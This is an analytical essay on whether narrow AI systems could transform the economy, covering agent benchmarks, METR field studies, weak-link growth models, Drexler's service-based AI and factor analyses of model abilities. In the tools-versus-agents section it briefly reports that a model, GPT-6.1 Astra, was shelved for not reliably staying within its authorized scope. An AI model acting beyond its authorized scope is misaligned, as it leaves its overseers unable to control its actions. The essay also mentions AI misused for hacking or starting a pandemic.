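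Task selection can distort the growth rates. As agents improve, researchers will probably give them harder work, so the success rate can stay flat even though ability is rising. Selection can also inflate the success rate, because people don't delegate work they expect to go wrong. In OpenAI's figures, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. A team that split its requests equally between monitoring and writing serving code would record a 52% success rate. If it then gave the agents four coding tasks for every monitoring task, the rate would drop to 36% even though the agents hadn't changed.

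Running each new model on the same fixed set of real tasks would avoid this problem. Until a company publishes such a test, Naam's evidence is strong on how reliable agents are now but weaker on how fast they are improving. It also leaves open how useful unreliable agents can be. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* recounts a METR study which found that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Naam objects that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence.

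### Tests that require judgment

METR's November report found a similar gap on tasks where success is hard to define. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. Models designed new AI evaluations in the first, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In the second, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

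Models are also improving at designing evaluations. METR rated newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless a design can be acceptable without being worth using. Either way, this much progress in a year weakens the case that judgment will stay out of reach for decades. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, partly because expert opinion is the only available measure.

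Epoch AI ran a similar test using real tasks from its own work (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). It tried six models, including the two at the top of its capability index, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. This is useful evidence because it covers the newest models and comes from an organization with no obvious wish to see them fail, though a small research institute isn't a typical employer.

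### Field studies

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released in October 2025, tests AI agents on a broader sample of work. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, game development, video, and data analysis. The average project took a person about 29 hours and cost $632. An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer, and human evaluators compare the results. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the human's.

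At launch, the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. Claude Opus 4.5 later reached 3.75%, or nine projects. Evaluators found poor quality in about 46% of deliverables, missing or incomplete parts in 36%, and corrupt or unusable files in 18%. Opus 4.5 scored this low despite a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours on METR's tasks, but those tasks don't test the visual or audio skills that most of the projects need. The scores predate the improvements in computer use during 2026, so they are poor evidence of how GPT-6.2 Astra or Fable 5.2 would score. The benchmark excludes projects that require talking to the client, which probably makes it easier than freelancing.

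AI can also help people without finishing tasks on its own, and METR tested this in a randomized trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they had expected it to make them 24% faster and afterward believed it had made them about 20% faster.

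METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. This time AI seemed to reduce working time by 18% for the original programmers and 4% for the new ones, although both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these estimates too low, since 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. The original trial's 19% slowdown is therefore out of date, but the trial also showed that people can be badly wrong about their own productivity, which is a reason for caution about surveys in which employees estimate how much AI helps them.

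Research is harder to study because a competent result may still not be worth having. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two cases are a very small sample, and authors may be hard on work that differs from their own. But the combination of capable engineering and poor research judgment matches what METR found with its evaluation designs.

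METR has also tried to measure such work in money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is the cheaper choice only below that budget. METR's test case was a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which people spent an estimated $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed. METR tested six models, each with up to $10,000 to spend. Their horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, and the best model, Opus 4.8, achieved a gain of about 1.5%. Volunteers had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two, so the easy ideas were gone. METR also warns that its estimate of human costs is very uncertain.

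Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads. At the top of that range, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before. Programmers may be writing code that adds little, or the releases may be larger. AI may also have sped up coding but not testing, review or decisions about what to build, in which case those steps now limit output. Downloads are an imperfect measure of value too, since users have limited time and a better program may replace another one. Still, using lines of code to estimate AI's economic effect would have overstated it several times over.

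### The argument from slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a general explanation for this kind of gap in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful applications with it, and getting people and organizations to adopt them. Invention can move quickly, but each application has to work reliably in a particular setting, and adoption requires changes to habits, contracts, training and laws. They therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if the methods keep improving fast.

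The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests, but when outside researchers checked it on real patients, it missed two thirds of the cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its success came from detecting what doctors already suspected. Developers can discover such faults only by using a system where it has to work, and they have to go slowly when mistakes are dangerous. Google began developing self-driving cars in 2009, and the project, which became Waymo, didn't offer driverless rides to the general public until 2020.

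The theory does not easily explain how fast people have taken up language models. ChatGPT reached about 800 million weekly users less than three years after its release, and the leading AI companies' revenue has grown faster than superforecasters expected. A 2024 survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that nearly 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release, which was faster than the early adoption of the personal computer or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the comparison ignores how much people use AI. A personal computer was expensive, while a chatbot costs little or nothing to try, and the same survey implied that AI assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

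That was a good reply in 2025, but heavy use is now growing quickly among some users. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of computation a day on coding agents, at the prices customers pay, according to a September post by OpenAI (2026). By October the figure was $2,400. When researchers were asked what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. These researchers are unusual users, and their employer makes the product.

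A more basic objection is that slow adoption is weak evidence about what AI can do. A hospital may take years to buy even an excellent system because of budgets, liability and old software. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* makes the related point that companies won't hand over control just because AI sets a new record for autonomy.

Dwarkesh Patel rejects this defense. He argued in December 2025 that people blame slow adoption when the real problem is that AI lacks necessary abilities. Companies hire people all the time, even though hiring is risky and new employees need months to learn the job. An AI equivalent to a skilled worker could read all of a company's records in minutes, and its employer could copy it once it had proved itself, so companies should adopt it faster than they hire people. On this view, slow adoption is evidence that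 current systems still can't do most whole jobs.

Patel's argument is persuasive for ordinary office work, where employers can try an AI cheaply and mistakes are rarely fatal. It is weaker for medicine or aviation, where the law would delay even a perfect system. OpenAI's own data help to separate the two explanations, because OpenAI has fewer obstacles to adoption than almost any other workplace. Its researchers know the models well, have plenty of computing power and want to use them. Neither regulation nor unwilling managers can be the main reason their agents still fail at more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks.

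## How much automation a transformed economy needs

An agent that never failed would still have to do enough of the economy's work to transform it. How much is enough depends on what "transformative" means and on how much the remaining human work limits everything else.

### Three levels of transformation

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, call a change transformative if it is practically irreversible, meaning that even a determined group with plenty of resources couldn't undo it. They distinguish three levels by how broad and how extreme the change is:

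- Narrowly transformative AI permanently changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare.
- Transformative AI changes most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did.
- Radically transformative AI also causes drastic changes in measures of human progress, such as income and health, on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

Holden Karnofsky's "transformative AI" corresponds to the radical level, so AI could matter as much as electricity and still not meet his definition.

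The levels describe effects, so they set no minimum for how general a system must be. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think that wider use of the AI available when they wrote, in surveillance or in swarms of armed drones, could already have been narrowly transformative. They also think that many separate AI services could together reach the radical level. No single technology has clearly reached that level alone. The steam engine comes closest, but historians disagree about how much it contributed to the industrial revolution.

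Forecasters often define the threshold with a number. *Forecasting Transformative AI* sets it at AI replacing people in at least half of economically useful work, whether through one general system or many narrow ones. Other thresholds use economic growth. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson defined explosive growth as the world economy growing at least 30% a year, roughly ten times its recent pace. AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely explosive growth is science fiction* quotes the economist Matt Clancy, who uses a lower threshold of 20% and calculates that a decade of growth at that rate would bring about 90 years' worth of 20th-century progress.

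The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* points out that trend growth in output per person has never exceeded 3% a year in the world's leading economy. Ten years of 30% growth would multiply output by 1.3^10, or about 13.8.

### Weak links

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones proposed in 2019 that economists treat AI as the latest stage of a process that began with textile looms and steam engines, in which machines take over one task after another. In their model, growth depends on the tasks that machines have not taken over. Jones (2025) sums up this idea, which goes back to the economist William Baumol, as growth constrained by what is essential yet hard to improve. For example, playing a string quartet still takes four musicians as long as it did in Beethoven's time, so as everything else gets cheaper, live music makes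 up a larger share of the cost of a wedding.

Charles Jones calls such tasks weak links. The standard example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. It exploded in 1986 because cold weather had stiffened a rubber seal, and better engines or computers would not have saved it.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, turn this into a formula for total output Y:

Y = [average of yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

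Here yᵢ is the output of task i, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = 0, the economy combines tasks in fixed proportions, like a recipe in which extra flour is useless without extra eggs. At σ = 0.5, a 10% fall in the relative price of a task leads firms to use only about 5% more of it relative to other tasks, so they spend less on it. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and even unlimited amounts of some tasks yield a limited total output.

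Computers fit this pattern. In Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Charles Jones notes that a desktop machine now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its owner is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Jones and Tonetti add that information technology's share of income in American business fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even as computers became widespread. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen as computing got cheaper.

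### Ten years of 30% growth

The formula is simplest at σ = 0.5, where it becomes

1/Y = average of 1/yᵢ

Suppose that people do all the work at first, that every task produces one unit, and that AI then makes a share s of the tasks free and unlimited. Those tasks drop out of the average because 1/yᵢ falls to zero. If the displaced workers find nothing else to do, the other tasks still produce one unit each, and output rises to

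Y = 1/(1 − s)

If the displaced workers all move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, each of those tasks gets 1/(1 − s) times as much labor, and output rises to

Y = 1/(1 − s)²

Making half of all tasks free therefore doubles output if the workers stay where they are and quadruples it if they move. Spread over ten years, that would be growth of 7% or 15% a year. An AI that replaced people in half of all work could meet the definition in *Forecasting Transformative AI* and still produce growth far below 30% a year.

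To multiply output by 13.8, AI has to make about 93% of tasks free if displaced workers don't move to other jobs, or 73% if they all do. The actual share would probably be in between, because a former accountant can become a care assistant within a year but not a surgeon.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. The human share fell from 67% to 19%, so machines took over about 72% of the work people were still doing in 1950, almost the same as the 73% in the calculation. The estimate is shaky because it comes from asking ChatGPT to list tasks and judge when machines had taken them over. If the estimate is roughly right, automation on this scale has happened before, but it took 73 years instead of ten.

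The answer also depends heavily on the elasticity. In general, output rises by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)) if workers stay and by (1/(1 − s))^(1/(1−σ)) if they move. The share of tasks needed for a 13.8-fold increase is then:

| Elasticity σ | Workers stay | Workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 99.8% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 93% | 73% |
| 0.61 | 81% | 64% |
| 0.75 | 58% | 48% |
| 0.83 | 42% | 36% |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks. Their main evidence is studies that put the elasticity between capital and labor between 0.3 and 0.7, and they argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower, since switching a task from workers to machines is itself a form of substitution. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), models of AI-driven growth use values from 0.5 to 0.67. GATE, Epoch AI's model, uses 0.61 and allows for values up to 0.83. At an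 elasticity of 1, no task is essential, and making a single task free would make output infinite. This absurd result is a good reason to expect a value below 1, but it doesn't help much in choosing between 0.3 and 0.8.

### What the calculation leaves out

AI will not increase the output of any task without limit. If it increased the output of 93% of tasks tenfold, and workers stayed in their current tasks, total output would rise about sixfold at σ = 0.5, less than half as much as in the unlimited case.

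The gains from automation also tend to arrive late. A firm replaces a $30-an-hour clerk when software can do the same work for $30, so at first it saves nothing. It gains later, when the software costs $3. Jones and Tonetti find that this delayed benefit accounts for most past productivity growth, since machines improve much faster than people. They estimate that American business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth since 1950 if no more tasks had been automated after that year.

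Capital is missing too. Machines and buildings earn about a third of all income, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of the remaining two thirds pays for cognitive work, the kind someone could do remotely with a computer. If AI did all of that work for free, output would rise by less than a fifth with their elasticity of 0.3 and by half with an elasticity of 0.5. If the office workers then took up manual jobs and doubled the labor available there, output would double with an elasticity of 0.5. Doubling over a decade means growth of about 7% a year. An AI that did all cognitive work would be AGI by most definitions, so AGI without robots or new inventions might not bring anything close to explosive growth.

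Over time, however, capital makes growth faster. Higher output pays for more machines, which raise output again. In simulations by Jones and Tonetti, this feedback multiplies the effect of better machines by about 1.6.

The calculation's most important omission is new ideas. It assumes that people get no better at the remaining tasks, but free cognitive labor would include the work of engineers and scientists, who could design better tools for nurses and builders, or robots to replace them. Research has weak links too, such as experiments that take months. How much they slow progress is the main uncertainty in any estimate based on this model.

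New tasks are also hard to model. If every task is essential, adding one can reduce output, just as adding a step to a recipe can reduce how much a cook makes. Jones and Tonetti avoid this problem by treating inventions as new ways to do old tasks, such as tilling soil by hand, then with an ox, and then with a satellite-guided tractor. This works for farming, but it leaves out the value of things nobody could buy before and the new occupations that displaced workers could move into.

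Checking what the machines produce could become one of those occupations. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the limit on growth will be people's capacity to verify AI's work, since using AI to check AI creates false confidence when both miss the same errors. If checking took a tenth of the labor the work itself used to take, output could rise at most tenfold, even with every worker employed as a checker. But software can do some of the checking, as Lean did for the Riemann proof, so the constraint should matter most in fields where no such test exists, such as management or law.

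### Small gains or an explosion

Published estimates of AI's economic effect differ widely. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. He started from research suggesting that AI could affect about 20% of tasks. He assumed firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks, and that doing so would cut the cost of each by about 14%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14% gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the decade. Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of these inputs and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times as much.

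The elasticity of substitution explains almost none of this disagreement. Even if those 4.6% of tasks became completely free, the formulas above would give a gain of only 5–10% over ten years at σ = 0.5. Acemoglu's estimate is small mainly because he expects AI to take over few tasks and save only a modest amount on each.

Models of explosive growth instead assume that machines can eventually do everything, including research and building more machines. Output can then be reinvested in machines and research that raise output further, and no step has to wait for a person. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, traces the wide range of forecasts to assumptions about how many tasks AI covers, how much those tasks depend on other tasks, how quickly firms adopt AI and reorganize around it, and whether it speeds up innovation.

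Acemoglu's estimate was reasonable for the AI of 2023, which answered questions but could do little on its own. His inputs came from studies of tools much weaker than systems that can run a research project or prove the Riemann Hypothesis, so the estimate is poor evidence about such systems. Models that predict explosive growth assume the full automation that skeptics dispute, so they can show what would follow from full automation but aren't evidence that it will happen.

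Jones and Tonetti study the cases in between by projecting past automation forward. If machines keep improving at their historical rate across American business, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than on the present trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. Land and energy would run short before income became infinite, but the result shows how fast growth could accelerate once the last essential tasks are automated.

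In the slower projection, growth over the next 75 years looks practically the same whether machines eventually do every task or can never do the last 3%, so economists couldn't tell from growth figures which future they were in. The projections also depend on ChatGPT's estimate of past automation. If the true rate was half as high, the measured gap between how fast machines and people improve in American business falls from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1.

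Critics mostly attack the assumption that the future will resemble the past. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the split largely to how seriously economists take bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because automation will arrive sooner than Charles Jones is willing to consider. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a recent model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough. These critics can accept weak links and still reject the slow forecasts, because a weak link matters only while a person has to do that task. The dispute is therefore more about the pace of automation than about the formula.

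### One narrow ability with a very large effect

In the arguments so far, AI has to cover most of the economy to transform it. But one ability might be enough if it had a large enough effect on everything else. AI could, for example, discover drugs that prevent most cancers, or a material that makes batteries far cheaper.

Weak links are a problem for the simple version of this argument. Software accounts for about 2% of American output, and if all of it became free, output would rise by only about 2%, assuming an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5. To raise output by more than that, a narrow technology has to change how people do the tasks it doesn't automate.

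Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, observes that electricity's greatest benefits arose in the industries that used it, not in the electricity industry itself. Factories replaced a single steam engine and its belts with a motor on each machine, and could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. A cheap battery might similarly spread through transport and power grids. A better way to predict which molecules bind to a protein has fewer direct users, because most of its effect comes through drug development.

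The Haber process supports the case for narrow AI even better because it is a single chemical reaction. It combines nitrogen from the air with hydrogen to make ammonia, the basis of most artificial fertilizer. Fritz Haber demonstrated it in 1909, and Carl Bosch developed it for industry. By common estimates, nearly half of the people alive today depend on food grown with this fertilizer. The process mattered so much because a shortage of usable nitrogen was limiting harvests in much of the world. A narrow ability can have an enormous effect if it removes a shortage that limits something essential.

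Neither technology caused explosive growth, though. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through the spread of electricity, antibiotics and computers. Conversable Economist suggests that the economy may have needed these inventions just to keep growing at that rate, so the steady trend doesn't mean they were unimportant. But the trend is strong evidence against the idea that a single invention could raise growth to 30% a year. After ten years at that rate, the average builder, teacher and nurse would have to produce about 14 times as much as they do now, which no battery or drug would make possible.

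Growth may be the wrong measure for drugs. Conversable Economist raises the possibility that AI-based research could give the average person several more decades of healthy life, which might matter more than any effect on income. An increase in life expectancy that large would meet the radical standard of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, who include health among their measures of progress. A very narrow system could design such drugs, but each drug would still need trials in people, and testing whether a treatment adds 20 years of life would take many years.

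An AI with one strong ability can cause harm more easily than it can bring broad economic benefits. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because breaking a single link can do great damage. His example is someone using an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

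The formula supports him. Suppose an essential service accounts for 2% of output, again with σ = 0.5. If it becomes free, total output rises by 2%. If an attack cuts it to a tenth of its normal level, total output falls by 15%, and if it drops to a hundredth, by 66%. People would improvise, so these losses are probably too high unless the failure is sudden and lasting. The asymmetry remains, though, and it is stronger at lower elasticities. Attackers can also choose which service to disrupt more freely than inventors, who have to work on whichever problems happen to be solvable, can choose what to improve.

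### Which meanings narrow AI can satisfy

A single narrow system can be narrowly transformative. Nuclear weapons are the precedent, and an AI that made cyberattacks or biological weapons much easier would also qualify. A narrow system would reach the middle level only if it led to a product that spread through most of the economy, as electricity did. A breakthrough in materials could spread that widely, probably over decades.

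No single narrow system could reach the growth thresholds just by doing its own job well, with the possible exception of an AI limited to AI research, which would produce more capable AI. At an elasticity of 0.5, ten years of 30% growth requires automating 73–93% of all tasks, and many of those must be physical, since cognitive work makes up only about a third of the economy by cost. A large collection of narrow systems could automate that many tasks, and could therefore replace people in half of all work. But the collection would be as broad as the economy, and someone would still have to coordinate it and adapt it whenever the work changed.

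If transformation is measured by human welfare instead of growth, even the radical level doesn't strictly require an AI with broad capabilities. A narrow system could reach it by greatly extending healthy life or, more easily, by helping someone start a pandemic that reversed a century of progress.

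## Whether powerful narrow systems can be built without general ones

A collection of narrow systems could automate much of the economy only if engineers can build strong ones for most kinds of work, and if those systems can operate together without a general system directing them. AlphaFold shows that strong narrow systems are possible for some tasks. It's much less clear that a narrow system could draft contracts or run a laboratory, since both require language, planning and a lot of background knowledge.

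### Services in place of a general agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) made the best-known case for doing without a general agent. He calls his proposal "Comprehensive AI Services". A service performs a bounded task, such as translating a document, with bounded time and resources, and then stops. Developers keep adding services until together they cover everything people want done. Under this proposal, general intelligence belongs to the whole collection, which includes services that develop new services on request.

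The proposal relies on a distinction between learning and competence. A person learns and acts with the same brain, but an AI company can train a system in one place and sell a product that no longer learns. In Drexler's example of self-driving cars, a central development system can learn from millions of miles of driving a day, while each car only has to drive. A product with a fixed purpose is also easier to test before release.

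Drexler's services perform narrow tasks but may have very broad knowledge. He thinks the best translator would know psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, because people write about all of them. Such a translator is a borderline case of narrow AI, because it does only one job, but anyone able to retrain it could probably turn it into a chemistry assistant with little extra data.

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the proposal with Drexler, agreed that services could replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before a single superhuman AGI existed. But he doubted that complex work divides into neat parts. To write his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went, and draw on everything else he knew. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas and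 another would write the comments. Engineers could let the parts learn their own ways of exchanging information, but then people would no longer know what each part did, and that knowledge is the main attraction of services.

Ngo also pointed out that people use the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need those faculties, building them once takes less work than building them separately for each service. Companies divide work among specialists, but every employee is a general intelligence who can notice when the division isn't working.

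The history of language models since 2019 mostly supports Ngo on this point. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after Drexler's report, argues that he missed the importance of foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt cheaply to many tasks. In its example, automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion. Automating fifty tasks would then cost $50 trillion, and companies would work through them slowly, starting with the most profitable. If a general model instead costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but all fifty cost only about $1.05 trillion.

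These numbers are invented, and they leave out the cost of running the model. A large general model is expensive to run, so once a developer has adapted it to translation, they can save money by compressing it into a smaller model that is good only at translation. Developers would therefore still sell narrow systems, but most would be made from a few general models. Cheap narrow systems would then depend on general ones already existing.

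Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project claim that many narrow AIs could act as one general system. Drexler would agree that the collection is general, though he denies that it must behave like a single agent with its own goals. Whether the claim is right depends on who coordinates the parts. Suppose a company has separate systems for translation, contracts and accounting, and its owner asks whether to open an office in Lisbon. Someone has to work out which questions to ask, send them to the right systems, and notice when the answers conflict. If a person does this, the systems are general only with that person's help. An AI doing this would need a broad understanding of the world, as Ngo argued about any "overseer" service. A collection of narrow systems can therefore act as a general one, but probably only if at least one of them isn't very narrow.

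### Tools and agents

A related proposal would limit what AI does instead of what it knows. Holden Karnofsky suggested that developers could build powerful AI as a tool, like Google Maps, which calculates a route and leaves the driving to the user. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the writer Gwern, argues that such tools would lose out to agents, which act on their own conclusions.

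Part of the argument is economic. If human approval takes up half the time a trading program needs for each decision, making the program infinitely fast would at most double the speed of decisions. People can also start to make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where players could consult chess programs, people at first improved on the programs' moves. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

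Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because choosing actions helps a system learn and think. A system that can decide which data to study, how long to think, and when to run an experiment or search a database should get better answers from the same resources. An agent can always choose not to act, so in principle it can do at least as well as a tool. This assumes the agent has learned when not to act. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorized scope, shows that developers can't assume that it has.

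Critics of the essay reply that most of a model's intelligence comes from predicting a fixed body of text, so the agent can be a thin layer on top. Current systems fit this description fairly well, since a removable harness turns a model into an agent. But Gwern seems to have been right about the demand for agents, since customers now pay AI companies a great deal for ones that write software and operate computers.

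This argument is about autonomy, however, and doesn't show that the winning systems must be general. AlphaGo chose its own moves and learned from the results, yet it could only play Go. Competition may turn a narrow trading tool into a narrow trading agent, but it pushes toward generality only when the job requires handling many kinds of problems.

### How to extract a general factor

If a single underlying ability produced all of a model's skills, building a narrow system that was very good at one thing would be hard. Researchers have looked for such an ability with a method that psychologists developed for people. They give many models the same tests and check whether the models that do well on one tend to do well on the others. They then try to explain the correlations with one hidden quantity, g:

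score of model i on test j = λⱼ · gᵢ + noise

The scores and g each have mean zero and variance one. The loading λⱼ measures how strongly test j depends on g. If the noise in each test is unrelated to g and to the noise in the other tests, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings.

Suppose a mathematics test correlates at 0.72 with a reading test and at 0.63 with a coding test, and the reading and coding tests correlate at 0.56. The squared loading for mathematics is 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, so g accounts for 81% of the variance in models' mathematics scores. The same calculation gives 64% for reading and 49% for coding, an average of about 65%. With more than three tests, one factor rarely reproduces every correlation exactly, so analysts choose the loadings that fit best and add factors if the remaining correlations are too large.

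In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analyzed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. The scores correlated positively, and a general factor accounted for much of the pattern, alongside a narrower factor for knowledge and reading. Models with more parameters scored higher on both factors, with diminishing returns. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the general factor reflected intelligence or just achievement, meaning accumulated expertise.

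Ryan Burnell and colleagues had reached a different conclusion in 2023, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They analyzed 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors (reasoning, comprehension, and basic language modeling) explained the results better than one. The factors also related differently to model size. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because separate factors can correlate with each other and have a general factor above them, as in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human abilities. But 29 models are very few for working out the structure of 27 tasks.

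### What Epoch's index assumes

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which appears in many arguments about the speed of AI progress, begins with a single dimension. Epoch AI assumes that each model has one capability number, much as a chess player has an Elo rating. The index combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's overview. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind it, the expected score is

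score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which measures how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

The formula makes it possible to compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks have difficulties of 150 and 170, and both have a slope of 0.1. A model that scores 73% on the easier benchmark has a capability of about 160. Another model that scores 50% on the harder one has a capability of 170, so it ranks higher. Epoch AI works out the difficulties from other models that were tested on both benchmarks.

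This is useful for measuring overall progress, but it can't show that one ability lies behind the scores, because the formula is built on that assumption. A model that is brilliant at mathematics and poor at everything else gets a middling number on the index, too low for its mathematics and too high for the rest. In a separate analysis in November 2025, Epoch AI looked for differences between models that a single number hides, and found a second dimension that separated models good at agent tasks from those good at vision and mathematics. Epoch called it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's models scored highest on it.

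### Scale as a common cause

Scores can correlate strongly without depending on a common ability. In a primary school, children with bigger feet read better because they are older. Model size could play the same role as age, since larger models have usually also had more data and computation. The standard check is to calculate the correlation that remains between tests A and B after allowing for scale, S:

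(r_AB − r_AS · r_BS) / √((1 − r_AS²)(1 − r_BS²))

If each test correlates at 0.9 with scale and the tests correlate at 0.81 with each other, no correlation between them remains after controlling for scale. Even if they correlate at 0.9 with each other, the remaining correlation is only 0.47.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, finds that this is a serious problem in practice. A standard factor analysis of public leaderboard results produced a dominant factor that seemed to be a proxy for model size. The factor disappeared when Kearns used a statistical model in which size influences several abilities and those abilities determine the scores, with some measurement error. This statistical model also fitted the data better than the standard factor analysis, after accounting for complexity, and predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better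 than a rival method based on scaling laws.

Scale is still a good reason to expect generality. If a larger pretraining run improves almost everything, a developer who pays for one gets a broad system, whether or not a single ability explains the improvement. But the correlations can't show that a developer who wanted only one ability would have to build a system with the others too, because nearly all the models in these studies learned from much the same internet text, and none was a specialized system like AlphaFold.

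The effect of scale also differs between subjects. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin et al., 2026) uses results from thousands of open models to estimate how well the best 2% score at each level of pretraining compute. On four of six benchmarks, this relationship hardly changed from one generation of models to the next, but on competition mathematics the best scores kept rising at the same level of compute. Models fresh from pretraining were already close to these top scores on a test of knowledge but far below them in mathematics, so later training added mathematical skill without a comparable gain in knowledge.

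Such differences can produce very uneven profiles alongside a strong general factor, because the factor describes how models differ from one another, not how their abilities compare with a person's. On Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for long-term memory storage. If every model gets zero for memory, those scores don't vary and can't affect the correlations. A factor analysis could therefore find that one factor explains nearly all the variation between models, yet miss an ability that every model lacks.

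### General systems overtake specialists in mathematics and programming

Another approach is to compare specialized and general systems on the same task. In July 2024, two DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, scored 28 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof searched for proofs in the formal language Lean and solved two algebra problems and one in number theory. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Neither solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. People translated the problems into formal language, and AlphaProof took up to three days on some, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

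A year later, an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think, a general system, scored 35 points, which was enough for gold and more than the narrow systems had scored. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in English within the contest's time limit. OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental general-purpose reasoning model, based on grading by former medalists.

The comparison is imperfect. Deep Think was a general system, but Google had given it extra training on mathematical proofs and general hints about how to approach Olympiad problems. The specialized systems also relied on general methods, because AlphaProof started from a pretrained language model and a version of Gemini translated its practice problems into Lean. Specialized systems also kept improving, and in 2025 Harmonic's Aristotle, which also produces Lean proofs, solved five of the six problems too.

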